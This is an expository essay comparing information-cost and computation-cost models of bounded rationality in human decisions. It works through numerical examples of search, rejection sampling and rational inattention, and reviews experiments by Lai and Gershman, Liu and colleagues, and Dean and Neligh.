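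When memory has a cost, people trade the effort of remembering against the effort of looking things up. Suppose someone is copying a long number. Each look at the original costs 2, and each digit costs 0.25 for every turn it spends in memory, so the first digit of a batch costs 0.25, the next 0.5, and so on. Taking four digits at a time costs 1.13 per digit, less than taking three (1.17) or five (1.15). If the original is in another room and each look costs 8, the best batch size is eight digits. Lieder and Griffiths describe a model of this kind by Howes and colleagues. It uses the cost of misremembering, the person's memory capacity and the time needed to look up forgotten items to predict how many items people choose to memorize.

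The difference between a cost and a fixed capacity matters here too. Someone copying a number who can hold only four digits in memory will still take four at a time when the original is in another room. An assistant could help them a great deal by keeping the number in view. Lieder and Griffiths warn that a strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items might be disastrous for someone who can hold four.

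### Does choosing how to think cost too much?

Ortega and colleagues argue that models of this kind don't solve the problem of limited thought. Suppose a person who cannot find the policy with the highest utility U tries to maximize U′ = U − C instead, where C is the cost of thinking. Maximizing U′ also requires a perfect reasoner. It has its own cost, which the person should subtract too, and so on without end. Each new problem is also typically harder than the last. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that the sets of states and actions grow at each level. For example, someone with ten possible thoughts can form a thousand different sequences of three if thoughts can repeat.

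Ortega and colleagues prefer to describe a person who only tries to find the best policy and is interrupted at an unpredictable moment. To an outside observer, the result looks like a deliberate compromise between utility and cost, but the person never weighed the two.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't have to solve the problem themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already given them good procedures for most decisions. They only have to carry one out. In the sampling example, working out the threshold of 0.86 takes some mathematics, but to follow it a shopper needs only a sense of what counts as good enough, which can come from experience. Where people do choose between strategies, Lieder and Griffiths expect them to use rough rules for that too, so they will sometimes act too hastily and sometimes think too long.

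This reply stops the regress for familiar decisions but is less convincing for new ones. Lieder and Griffiths largely accept this when they list people who are still adapting to a new environment among the hard cases for their method. In a commentary published with their article, Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford add that people can't learn the statistics of an environment with certainty from a finite amount of experience, so learning itself may limit how good a procedure can become. People tend to ask an assistant for help with things they haven't done before, so a model of a half-learned procedure may predict their behavior better than a model of the best one.

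In *Rational representations of uncertainty*, Isaac Davis makes the related criticism that many of these models explain why a pattern of behaviour would be justified but not how people come to behave that way. The models typically start from the ideal statistical answer and assume that people approximate it by sampling. But for many common problems even approximating that answer is intractable, and a simple rule that ignores the ideal can do better with the same resources. Davis wants modellers to ask how people represent a problem, as well as what they do with that representation.

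### Does every behaviour fit some cost?

The modeller chooses which mental operations a person has and what each one costs. This freedom, like the freedom to choose a default policy, can make almost any behaviour look optimal. If someone examines nine options in the sampling example, any cost between 0.0091 and 0.0111 per sample makes nine the best number, and a different cost could make any other number the best. To test the model, the modeller has to keep the cost fixed and change something else. If the stakes double, the model predicts between 12 and 14 samples for the same range of costs, and a person who still stopped at nine would contradict it.

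In another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that researchers use time as the limit in one task, memory in the next and attention in a third. They worry that this leads to "just-so" explanations, and propose using the capacity of an information channel as the limit in all tasks. Lieder and Griffiths answer that channel capacity suits limits on what people can represent, but that people are also limited in how much they can compute with a representation. They want modellers to base their assumptions on independent measurements, such as tests of processing speed or memory span. When that is impossible, they say, modellers should judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour that wasn't used to fit it.

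Few models meet this standard yet. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that researchers often have to estimate the limits by fitting them to behaviour, which can make the models hard to refute. According to the psychologist Cvetomir Dimov, one reason is that even simple behaviour involves most of the mind, so an experiment rarely isolates one resource. An assistant may have an easier task if it can watch the same person in many situations, since it can estimate the person's limits in some situations and test those estimates in others.

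Another worry is that researchers may start by assuming that people make the best use of their resources and end up claiming that they do. Lieder and Griffiths call optimality a methodological device for finding plausible mechanisms, but they also write that people's decision mechanisms "appear to be surprisingly resource-rational", which is a claim about people. They agree with a critic that successful models could show only that the assumption is useful, not that it is true.

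Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus think the claim is false. They point to drunk drivers, people who die taking selfies and parachutists who forget to pull the ripcord. Lieder and Griffiths reply that a good procedure only has to do well on average across the situations a person's mind has adapted to, so a few disasters don't refute the claim. Their reply is logically correct, but nobody has a full list of those situations, so the modeller has another free choice.

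The assumption that people think optimally is safer as a benchmark. When researchers specify the task and its costs, they can measure how far people fall short and in which direction. Lieder and Griffiths cite a comparison in which people judging simple visual displays gathered more information than was optimal before deciding, although psychologists have often concluded that people think too little. They also cite a planning study in which people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they took, but chose the same mental step as the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. An assistant that assumed optimal thinking would have predicted these people's success fairly well, but would often have been wrong about what they would consider next.

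## When do the two costs agree, and when do they come apart?

A person can follow an information-cost policy exactly without calculating any of its probabilities. They draw an option from their default policy and accept it with probability

exp(β(U − Umax)),

where U is the option's utility and Umax is the utility of the best one. If they reject it, they draw again. They always accept the best option, and the further another option falls short of it, the less likely they are to accept that option. Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling, and Ortega and colleagues prove that it produces the information-cost policy.

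The proof is short. On any single draw, the person draws and accepts option a with probability Q(a) exp(β(U(a) − Umax)). These probabilities have the same proportions as Q(a) exp(βU(a)), the weights in the policy formula, and a rejection only returns the person to the start. Adding them up gives the chance that a draw ends the search, which is Z/exp(βUmax). On average, the person therefore needs

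exp(βUmax)/Z

draws. Since P(a)/Q(a) = exp(βU(a))/Z, this is also the ratio of chosen to default probability for the best option, and no other option has a larger ratio. In the earlier example with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the person needs 3.4 draws on average at β = 1 and 8.6 at β = 3.

The two kinds of model can therefore describe the same person. An observer can work out an information cost from the person's choices alone, and a computation cost from the number of draws. The person never has to weigh the cost of thinking, so the regress objection doesn't apply.

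They do need to know how good the best option is. If they overestimate it, they still get the same policy, but the number of draws grows by a factor of exp(β × the overestimate). If they underestimate it, they treat every option above their estimate as equally acceptable, which changes the policy.

### Bits and draws

Suppose someone is choosing among 1,000 flats. One suits them and is worth 1, and the others are worth 0. Their default policy gives every flat the same probability, and β is 7. On each draw they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the right flat, which they accept. They also have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of accepting a wrong one, because exp(−7) is about 0.0009. They therefore end up with the right flat with probability 0.52, after 523 draws on average. The information cost of this policy is 2.9 nats, or 4.2 bits.

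With a million flats, the same success rate takes 9.4 bits of information or about 523,000 draws. The number of draws has grown a thousandfold, while the information cost has only slightly more than doubled.

Information grows with the logarithm of search effort, but the KL divergence isn't simply the logarithm of the number of draws. The logarithm of 523 is 6.3 nats, and the divergence is only 2.9. The derivation by Ortega and colleagues accounts for the gap:

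log(average draws) = D(P‖Q) + β(Umax − average utility).

The person in the example falls short of the best flat by 0.48 on average, and 7 × 0.48 accounts for the missing 3.3 nats. This gap closes when the person almost always picks the best option. When they often settle for less, the divergence can be small even when the search is long. In the example it is 2.9 nats, which taken alone would suggest about 19 draws.

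A constant cost per nat and a constant cost per draw therefore lead to very different behaviour. Someone with a cost of 1/7 per nat (β = 7) finds the right flat 52% of the time among 1,000 flats, but only 0.1% of the time among a million. If the right flat among the million is worth 2 instead of 1, their success rate rises to about 55%.

Suppose another person pays 0.0005 per draw. Finding the right flat among 1,000 takes 1,000 draws on average and costs 0.5, so they keep looking until they find it. Every draw has the same chance of success, so if one draw is worth its cost, the next one is too. A search among a million flats would cost 500 on average, and they won't begin unless the right flat is worth more than that. To make them search the larger set, the right flat must be worth a thousand times as much as before, whereas for the person who pays per nat it had to be worth only twice as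 much.

People facing the two costs also respond differently to stakes. If the value of the right flat among the original 1,000 rises to 2, the person with a cost per nat finds it 99.9% of the time instead of 52%. The person with a cost per draw was already searching until they found it, so their behavior doesn't change.

Adding options matters here only if it makes good ones rarer. Ortega and colleagues simulated rejection sampling among a million options whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The number of options examined rose roughly in proportion to β, while each increase in β improved the average utility by less. The total number of options made no difference as long as the mix of good and bad ones stayed the same. If a website doubles its listings without changing their quality, neither cost predicts a longer search for someone who samples at random,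 but someone who checks every listing will take twice as long.

Under rejection sampling, the number of draws varies widely. Among the 1,000 flats, the person has to allow nearly 1,600 draws to be 95% sure of finishing. But each draw starts afresh, so long searches end in good choices no more often than short ones. People could easily violate this prediction. If they choose better when they think for longer about the same problem, they are not using rejection sampling, even if their choice probabilities fit the information-cost formula.

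### How many nats is the best of nine?

A person who draws n options and takes the best can also be given an information cost. Suppose utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Taking the best of n makes an option of utility u more likely than a random pick would by a factor of nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor. The average of log u for the best of n options is −1/n, so the cost is

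log n − (n − 1)/n

nats. Taking the best of 9 costs 1.31 nats and taking the best of 19 costs 2.00.

Several procedures reach the same average utility of 0.9, so we can compare their costs.

| Procedure | Average draws | Information (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the first option above 0.8 | 5 | 1.61 |
| Take the best of 9 | 9 | 1.31 |
| Rejection sampling at β = 10 | 10 | 1.30 |

The procedure with the fewest draws has the highest information cost. Accepting the first option above 0.8 saves draws because the person never turns down a good option to look for a slightly better one. But it also excludes every option below 0.8, and such a sharp cut-off has a high information cost. Accepting a poor option now and then would lower that cost. An assistant that judged who had searched the most using only the information in people's choices would therefore rank these three procedures in the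 wrong order.

Taking the best of 9 samples uses only slightly more nats than the minimum needed for the same average utility. From choices in this one task, it would be hard to distinguish someone who does this from someone with an information cost of 0.1 per nat. Their choices diverge when the stakes change. The table shows how far each falls short of the best possible option on average, as a share of the range of utilities. The computation cost is 0.01 per sample, as in the earlier example.

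| Stakes | Shortfall with a price per nat | Shortfall with a price per sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Doubled | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Quadrupled | 0.025 | 0.05 |

Each halving of the shortfall takes about 0.69 more nats and about doubles the number of samples needed. It therefore adds the same amount each time to a cost measured in nats, but a growing amount to a cost measured in samples.

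### Does every resource rise with information?

In their 2018 work on systems of agents, Gottwald and Braun use the KL divergence as a stand-in for other costs on the grounds that "any resource must be monotone in processed information". If this were true in general, a person who processed more information would always use more time, energy or steps of thought.

In their 2019 work, Gottwald and Braun give a more careful account of what it means to reduce uncertainty. They define an elementary computation as a transfer of probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. This is the reverse of the transfer of income from a richer person to a poorer one that economists use to compare inequality. For example, a person who starts with three equally likely options can move 1/6 from the third to the first, which leaves probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One policy has less uncertainty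 than another if a series of such transfers can turn the second into the first, ignoring the order of the options.

Gottwald and Braun allow for a default that isn't uniform by dividing the options into equally likely parts. If three options have default probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, they are divided into one, three and two parts, each with probability 1/6. The person then moves probability between these parts. Gottwald and Braun define a cost function as any quantity that rises whenever such transfers reduce uncertainty.

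Some policies cannot be ranked this way. No series of transfers leads from probabilities of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 to probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, or back. Two valid cost functions can therefore disagree about which of these policies takes more thought. But Gottwald and Braun prove that all valid cost functions agree on the order of the policies a person adopts as β rises, if the person starts from a fixed default and the cost is KL divergence. Each increase in β reduces uncertainty according to every cost function in the class. Within a single decision, KL divergence therefore ranks these policies in the same order as the other cost functions, though it may be wrong about how much more one policy costs than another.

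The number of steps a person needs to gain a given amount of information depends on the procedure. Finding one name among 1,024 equally likely ones takes 10 bits. If the list is unsorted, a person has to check about 512 names on average. If it is alphabetical, they can find the name by halving the list ten times. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of about a million takes 20 bits but only 20 comparisons, so a person can remove twice as much uncertainty in far fewer steps than the unsorted list of 1,024 requires. Gottwald and Braun acknowledge in the later paper that the link between uncertainty and resources depends on the process. The 2018 claim is therefore reasonable for one procedure at a time, but not for comparing people who use different procedures.

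Preparation is another difficulty for the claim. Sorting the 1,024 names takes roughly 9,000 comparisons and saves more than that after about 18 searches, but the sorting itself brings the person no closer to choosing any particular name. A defender of the claim could answer that sorting removes nearly 8,800 bits of uncertainty about the order of the list. The claim then holds, but the cost depends on everything the person has worked out, not only on their policy. An assistant usually sees only what the person chooses, so it would have to guess the rest.

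### Paying for evidence

Economists have found a closer link between the two costs when people gather evidence before choosing. In the standard set-up, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945, a person wants to know which of two states holds, such as whether a bridge is open or closed. They watch a noisy signal at a constant cost per second and can stop at any moment. Morris and Strack (2019), in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information*, prove that the average cost depends only on the distribution of the person's final beliefs, not on the rule they used to decide when to stop.

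If q is the probability that the person gives to one of the states, the cost is proportional to the average change in

L(q) = q log(q/(1 − q)) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/q)

between the start and the end. A constant price per second of sampling is therefore exactly equivalent to an information cost. But it is not the entropy cost of rational inattention.

Morris and Strack obtain an entropy cost only by making the cost per second proportional to q(1 − q). Each second then costs the most when the person thinks both states are equally likely, and about 1/25 as much when they are 99% sure. The table compares the two costs for a person who starts at 50% and stops at a given level of certainty, with both costs scaled to equal 1 at 90%.

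| Certainty on stopping | Constant price per second | Entropy cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 99.9% | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1.9 |

Going from 99.9% to complete certainty adds almost nothing to an entropy cost, but at a constant cost per second the added cost would be infinite, because no finite amount of evidence is enough. Morris and Strack think a cost per second that falls as certainty grows may suit mental processing, but they find it less natural for gathering physical information.

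Which cost a person faces can greatly change their behaviour. In one example, a person divides a fixed supply between two possible states of the world and can consume only the part set aside for the state that occurs. If their utility is logarithmic, the value of information has the same mathematical form as the entropy cost. A person facing the entropy cost therefore learns the state for certain if a nat costs less than 1 unit of utility, and learns nothing if it costs more. A person facing a constant and sufficiently low cost per second gathers some evidence and stops before they are certain.

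When there are more than two states, how alike they are affects the sampling cost but not the mutual-information cost. In the model that Morris and Strack use, the cost of telling two states apart rises with the inverse square of the difference between their average signals. If the signal is a noisy estimate of a journey time, telling 20 minutes from 21 takes 400 times as much sampling as telling 20 from 40 with the same confidence. With a mutual-information cost, both distinctions cost the same, at most one bit if the two times are equally likely. The constant-cost sampling model also rules out some combinations of final beliefs that a mutual-information cost would allow, because the person can't choose which states the signal separates.

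In *Rational Inattention when Decisions Take Time*, Hébert and Woodford (2019) model a person who chooses what kind of evidence to gather at each moment and when to stop. They prove that this person makes the same choices as one who gets all their information at once. The equivalence holds for every information cost that equals the average fall in some measure of uncertainty, including mutual information. This gives economists a reason to use such costs that doesn't depend on Sims's comparison of a person to a communication channel.

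Because the result covers so many costs, we need experiments to find out which of them people have. According to Hébert and Woodford, costs that depend on how similar the states are arguably fit the results of Dean and Neligh's experiments better than mutual information does.

Decision times can distinguish between models that predict the same choices. In some versions of the Hébert and Woodford model, beliefs drift gradually until the person is sure enough to act. In others, the person waits for an occasional piece of evidence that changes their mind at once. Both versions predict the same choice probabilities but can predict different distributions of decision times. An assistant that records how long people hesitate could therefore learn something that it couldn't learn from their choices alone.

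Hesitation needs careful interpretation. When each second of thought has the same cost, people decide quickly if the evidence is very clear, because they soon know the answer, or very poor, because more thought wouldn't help enough to justify the time. They take longest over problems of intermediate difficulty.

### Information that a person can use

Entropy and mutual information don't measure how hard it is to work something out. The digits of 8,051 determine whether it is prime, so in Shannon's sense, anyone who has read the number has no uncertainty left about the answer. But a person who tries the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to find that it equals 83 × 97. For 8,052, the last digit is enough to show that it isn't prime. In both cases, a correct yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit.

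*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) redefines information so that it depends on what an observer can compute. V is the set of prediction rules the observer can use. The observer's uncertainty about an outcome is the average of −log(the probability that the best rule in V gave to what happened). The usable information in a clue is how much the clue lowers this uncertainty. When V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

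Suppose a hall light has two switches and is on when exactly one is up. If all four combinations are equally likely, the positions of the switches carry one bit of information about the light. Someone who can combine the two positions can use the whole bit. Someone whose rules can use only one switch gets no usable information, even if they can see both.

Computation can also create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans. Decoding the messages can't raise that mutual information, because processing a message never increases its mutual information with anything else. But a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing until someone decodes them. An assistant that explains a document similarly makes its information easier to use. If the person already had the document, the explanation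 would add nothing in a model that measures only mutual information.

Later work has applied the measure to single cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that usable information can be negative in a single case, meaning the observer would have predicted better by ignoring the clue. The average can't be negative, because the definition always lets the observer ignore a clue.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and separate what a limited observer can learn from what will always look random to them. They consider every computer program that can predict the data within a time limit and pick the one that minimizes

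length of the program + average number of bits needed to encode the data with its predictions.

Epiplexity is the length of this program, and it measures the structure that the observer can find. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which measures what the observer can't predict. When the observer has more time, epiplexity typically rises and time-bounded entropy falls.

Finzi and colleagues' clearest example of the two costs diverging is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. If the generator turns a 200-bit seed into a million bits, the string has a Shannon entropy of only 200 bits. They prove that, for an observer limited to efficient computation, the string's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length and its epiplexity is close to zero. The result assumes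 that secure generators exist, as modern cryptography does.

They also ran experiments with neural networks. In one, the networks had to predict how a row of 64 cells, each on or off, would look after 48 steps of a simple rule. They soon learned to predict the results of one rule almost perfectly, improved slowly on another throughout training, and made no progress on a third. The three rules are about equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run, but the amount the networks could learn from them differed greatly.

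In another experiment, networks learned from records of chess games. Some records listed the moves and then the final position, and others put the position first. In Shannon's theory, both orders carry the same total information. With enough computation, the networks had more trouble predicting the position-first records but learned more structure from them, probably because they had to work out how the game could have reached that position. At small computation budgets the difference disappeared. These results are about machines, but they show that some differences appear only with a larger budget.

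Usable information and epiplexity take account of computation while still using bits as their unit, but they don't replace a computation-cost model. To calculate either one, the modeller first has to decide which rules a person can use or how long they can think. Both measures then ignore differences in time and effort within that limit, so a rule that takes one step counts the same as one that takes nearly the whole budget. The measures can show how much information a person could get from a situation, but to predict how hard the person will try, the modeller still has to assign a computation cost to each step.

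### Predictions that separate the models

In the search for a flat, a person who incurs a cost for each draw looks like someone whose cost per nat changes with the number of flats. The models therefore make different predictions only if the cost per nat stays the same across tasks. In the table, both this cost and the default are fixed. The figures in the first two rows come from the examples with evenly spread utilities and with one suitable flat.

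| What changes | Price per nat | Price per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The stakes double | The average shortfall halves | The average shortfall falls by about 30% |
| Good options become 1,000 times rarer | A prize twice as large restores the success rate | Search requires a prize 1,000 times as large |
| Someone sorts the list | No change | Fewer steps, and often better choices |
| Two states become more alike | No change | More sampling, or more mistakes |
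| A person who is 99.9% sure wants to be certain | A small extra cost | No finite amount of sampling is enough |

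## Which model explains quick and practised choices?

When the options are in view and people have already learned which one suits each situation, they have little left to search for. An information-cost model should do well here, because it explains mistakes by how little people's actions depend on the situation. In most experiments on these choices, a picture appears and the participant presses a key. Each picture has at least one best key. Researchers use the responses to estimate policy complexity, which here is the mutual information between pictures and keys.

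### A bias towards frequent actions

For *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (2024), Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman gave 200 online participants three tasks of this kind. Each block had three pictures and three keys, and participants learned from feedback which keys earned a reward. They normally had two seconds to respond.

In the first task, one picture appeared three times as often as each of the others, so participants pressed its key more than any other. When they made a mistake on one of the rarer pictures, they tended to press the common picture's key, although the other wrong key was just as likely to be rewarded. The effect was small, but it disappeared when all three pictures were equally common.

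In the second task, one key was right for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second right key. A participant could therefore press the shared key every time and always be right. For those two pictures, participants preferred the shared key to the other right key, whereas the Boltzmann model predicts that they would press both equally often. They also earned more, with less complex policies, than in a control condition where each picture had its own key.

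The third task added time pressure. Two pictures shared a best key and the third had its own. When the time limit fell from two seconds to one, policy complexity and rewards both fell. Participants mistakenly pressed the shared key more often for the third picture, but the corresponding mistakes on the first two pictures, where the shared key was correct, did not clearly increase. A general increase in random errors would not explain this difference, so hurrying made people rely more on habit. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) also varied the time available for a series of combinatorial puzzles, and found that a KL penalty captured the gradual shifts in people's choices. That experiment was designed to validate the KL model, not to compare it with a model of the steps people took.

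To study memory load, Lai and Gershman reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 40 people learned different numbers of pictures. The bias towards frequent keys appeared however many pictures people learned. It was slightly larger with more pictures, but did not grow steadily. The earlier experiment had a different purpose, so this is weaker evidence than the results on time pressure.

Lai and Gershman then fitted eight models to the choices and response times from their own three tasks. The five models that penalised policy complexity all fitted better than the three that did not. Those five scored too close together to choose between them on fit alone. Two of the other three were standard learning models with a Boltzmann choice rule. The third combined slow learning with a working memory that holds a few picture–key pairs and gradually forgets them.

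This working-memory model is the study's closest thing to a computation-cost rival, but it is not a strong one. It assumes people can hold a fixed number of items in memory and includes no cost for using that memory. The comparison also could not test the item limit. The model multiplies a free constant by the share of the pictures that fit in memory. Because every block had three pictures, the limit only rescaled a constant that could already take any value between 0 and 1.

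In a stronger alternative model, people consider keys one at a time, starting with those they press most often. As the previous section showed, someone who draws options from a default policy and accepts or rejects them can reproduce an information-cost policy exactly, and so would show the same bias. The bias is therefore good evidence that people have a default policy shaped by experience, but it doesn't show whether their choices are limited by the information they use or by the number of options they draw.

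### The cost of time and the cost of effort

Response times could help to separate the two models. Lai and Gershman suggest that the mind stores each action as a code, with shorter codes for more frequent actions, and reads the code one bit at a time. Someone who presses one key half the time and two others a quarter of the time each could use the codes 0, 10 and 11, and would read 1.5 bits on average. If each bit takes the same time to read, response time rises linearly with policy complexity. On this account, the information cost is also a computation cost, because reading each bit is a computational step.

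In all three tasks, participants with more complex policies responded more slowly, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. The models that did not penalise complexity predicted the opposite, because in those models people with more decisive policies decide sooner. But complexity alone did not explain the effect of practice, since in some conditions participants became faster while their policies became more complex. Lai and Gershman therefore added a second term to their model, which predicts slower responses when people are more undecided between actions.

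*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a separate response time for each situation. This time is a fixed delay plus an amount proportional to the KL divergence between the policy in that situation and the person's average behaviour. For the commuter in the earlier example, who usually walks, the divergence is about 0.11 nats on a dry day and 0.47 on a wet one, so the model predicts a slower choice when it rains.

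If thinking takes time, people might choose simple policies just to save time. In *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) tried to separate this motive from the desire to avoid the mental effort of using a complex policy. They ran four experiments and analysed data from 468 people.

In the first experiment, participants had three minutes per block to earn as much as they could, with a pause of 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds after each response. Being quick matters less when the pause is longer. Suppose a careful response takes 1 second and earns 0.75 points on average, while a guess takes 0.4 seconds and earns 0.375. With no pause, guessing earns 0.94 points per second and responding carefully earns 0.75. With a 2-second pause, the rates fall to 0.16 and 0.25, so responding carefully earns more. Participants did use more complex policies when the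 pauses were longer.

Participants' policies were still simpler, on average, than the ones that would have earned the most per second, so saving time does not fully explain why they simplified. In the fourth experiment, every trial lasted exactly 1.5 seconds, so responding faster saved no time. Participants again used simpler policies than the ones that would have earned the most, but they used more complex policies when a right answer could earn 2.5 cents than when it could earn 0.025 cents.

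Liu and colleagues compared three models of the mental cost. The first had no cost. The second made the cost proportional to policy complexity, as in standard rational inattention. The third added a term that grew with the square of complexity. The scores in the table measure how well each model predicts data not used to fit it, and higher scores are better.

| What changed | No mental cost | Proportional cost | Quadratic cost |
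| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause between trials | −404 | 134 | 162 |
| 2, 4 or 6 pictures | −418 | −142 | −105 |
| 2, 6 or 7 pictures | −862 | −256 | −222 |
| Size of the reward | −520 | −276 | −149 |

The quadratic cost did best every time, so each additional bit seems to take people more effort than the last. Liu and colleagues point out that something similar may be true of neurons, which use many synapses to send the same signal because each one is noisy. A constant cost per sample could produce the same pattern, since each additional bit usually takes more samples than the last. The study didn't fit a model of this kind, since all three of its models measure effort by policy complexity.

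Fitting the results for small rewards also required an extra assumption. In the low-reward block, participants could gain less than one cent in total by attending to the pictures, so almost any mental cost should have led them to ignore the pictures, but they still attended to them. To fit this block, the researchers assumed that a right answer was worth 75% as much to participants as in the high-reward block, although it paid a hundredth as much. People may simply like to be right, but choosing how much value to place on this gives modellers another way to make a cost fit the data.

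### A limit on information and a limit on options

Both costs may apply at once, so that a person responds too little to the situation and also considers too few actions. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (2025), by Shuze Liu and Samuel Gershman, combines a limit on policy complexity with a limit on the number of actions a person considers. To model someone who ignores some of the actions, Liu and Gershman delete those actions and work out the best policy for the rest.

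Liu and Gershman used simulations with 16 situations and 32 actions to study how a person should choose which actions to consider. When the simulated person could consider only a few actions and use only a simple policy, favouring actions that were good across most situations worked better than picking at random. This advantage disappeared when the person corrected for having considered some actions more often than others. The correction would lead to the ideal policy with unlimited samples, but it did poorly with a few.

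They then tested people on six pictures and seven keys. Each picture had one right key, which earned 1 point, and pressing a key that was right for a different picture lost 0.18 points. The seventh, safe key always earned 0.2 points. After training, participants completed 96 trials with each of three deadlines: 2 seconds, 1 second and 0.5 seconds. They lost 1 point if they missed a deadline. The researchers recruited 101 people and excluded 26 who had missed too many deadlines, which left 75.

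Calculating a few possible policies shows why the researchers had to measure the number of keys and policy complexity separately.

| Policy | Distinct keys | Policy complexity (bits) | Average points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always press the safe key | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Right key for one picture, safe key for the rest | 2 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Right key for three pictures, safe key for the rest | 4 | 1.79 | 0.60 |
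| Right key for every picture | 6 | 2.58 | 1.00 |
| Press the six risky keys at random | 6 | 0 | 0.02 |

With shorter deadlines, participants used less complex policies and fewer distinct keys, pressed the safe key more often, and earned less. Those who had done better in training used more complex policies and more keys. Using more keys also increased the reward associated with each additional bit of complexity, as the simulations had predicted.

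Liu and Gershman next tested which of the two quantities better predicted response time. Separately, each additional bit of policy complexity was associated with responses about 0.27 seconds slower, and each additional key with responses about 0.09 seconds slower. But people who used more keys also tended to have more complex policies (the correlation was 0.67), so either quantity might have predicted response time only because it was correlated with the other. When the researchers put both into one regression, policy complexity remained a strong predictor. The estimate for each key fell to about 0.015 seconds and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.02), and it was no longer significant when they changed the threshold for counting a key as used.

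Researchers have long known that people respond more slowly when they have more options. Liu and Gershman suggest that policy complexity may explain much of this effect, though they call for further tests. Their result still counts against the idea that practised people check every key they use, one by one, before each response.

It is much weaker evidence against computation costs in general. The number of different keys a person presses in a block doesn't show how many they consider on a given trial. They may think of only one, or think of several and reject most of them. Sampling could also explain why policy complexity and response time rise together. Someone who takes more samples before responding takes longer, and their response depends more reliably on the picture, which raises policy complexity. Liu and Gershman tested their predictions with regressions and did not fit a rival model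 with a cost for each step.

Neither limit explains the participants who did worst. Thirteen of the 75 averaged 0.15 points or less, although they could have earned 0.2 by always pressing the safe key. They used six or seven keys, but their choices depended little on which picture they saw. Always pressing the safe key would have been the least demanding policy under either limit, because it required no information about the picture and only one action. Liu and Gershman think these people may not have learned accurately how many points each key gave. Most of them had done poorly in training, and simulations that added errors to the learned values produced similarly large losses. The study's main results held when these participants were excluded. Researchers who fitted either model to these 13 people would probably mistake a lack of knowledge for the effort of thinking.

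### Does attention respond to incentives?

Economists have tested information costs with tasks in which people can see everything they need but have to decide how closely to look. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed students a screen of 100 red and blue balls and paid them according to the number of red balls and the action they chose. There was no time limit, so the students could have counted the balls and been right every time, but very few did.

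In the first experiment, the number of red balls was either 49 or 51. A safe option paid 50 points, and a second option paid slightly less with 49 red balls and slightly more with 51. Points increased the chance of winning a cash prize. The researchers then added a third option, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. This gave students a reason to look carefully. With 51 red balls, they now chose the second option 56% of the time, up from 28%.

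Matějka and McKay had predicted this effect from a mutual-information cost, and neither the Boltzmann model nor a KL penalty with a fixed default can explain it. But people could also behave this way if counting each ball took effort, since the new option makes counting more worthwhile.

The second experiment varied the stakes. Students had to say which of the two numbers of red balls was on the screen, and a right answer added 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points to their chance of winning $40. Their accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest stakes to 75% at the highest. Dean and Neligh tested whether any information cost could explain each student's choices. In this task, the test requires only that students use what they learned sensibly and become no less accurate as the stakes rise. About 81% of students did not significantly violate these conditions.

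This is good evidence that attention responds to incentives, and it counts against a fixed capacity for information, which would have kept accuracy the same at all stakes. It does not show that the cost is for information rather than computation. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) describes a test of this kind that covers search and step-by-step processing of evidence as well as rational inattention, so people for whom each step is costly could pass it too.

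The same experiment provides strong evidence against the usual Shannon cost, in which each bit of mutual information adds the same amount. In that model, the log-odds of a right answer rise in proportion to the reward, so someone who is right 75% of the time for 95 points would be right only 51% of the time for 5 points, and someone who is right 67% of the time for 5 points would be almost perfect for 95. The students' accuracy changed much less than the model predicts in either case.

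Averaging over students with different costs could produce a weak response like this even if each student followed the Shannon model. But Dean and Neligh also compared pairs of reward levels for individual students. Accuracy rose significantly less than the Shannon model predicted in 66 of 221 comparisons, and significantly more in only 8. When they allowed the cost to be a power of mutual information, the best-fitting power for the combined data was about 4.2. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that each additional bit costs more than the last, although the tasks were very different.

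A constant cost per second of looking would not explain these results either. In the model that Morris and Strack analysed, someone who was right 67% of the time for 5 points would be right about 98% of the time for 95 points, which is lower than the Shannon prediction but still far above 75%. Students might also have valued being right for its own sake, as Liu and colleagues assumed. If the Shannon model includes a fixed bonus for each right answer, its predictions come within about one percentage point of the average accuracy at all four reward levels. But the bonus would have to be worth about 158 points, which is more than the value of winning the prize for certain.

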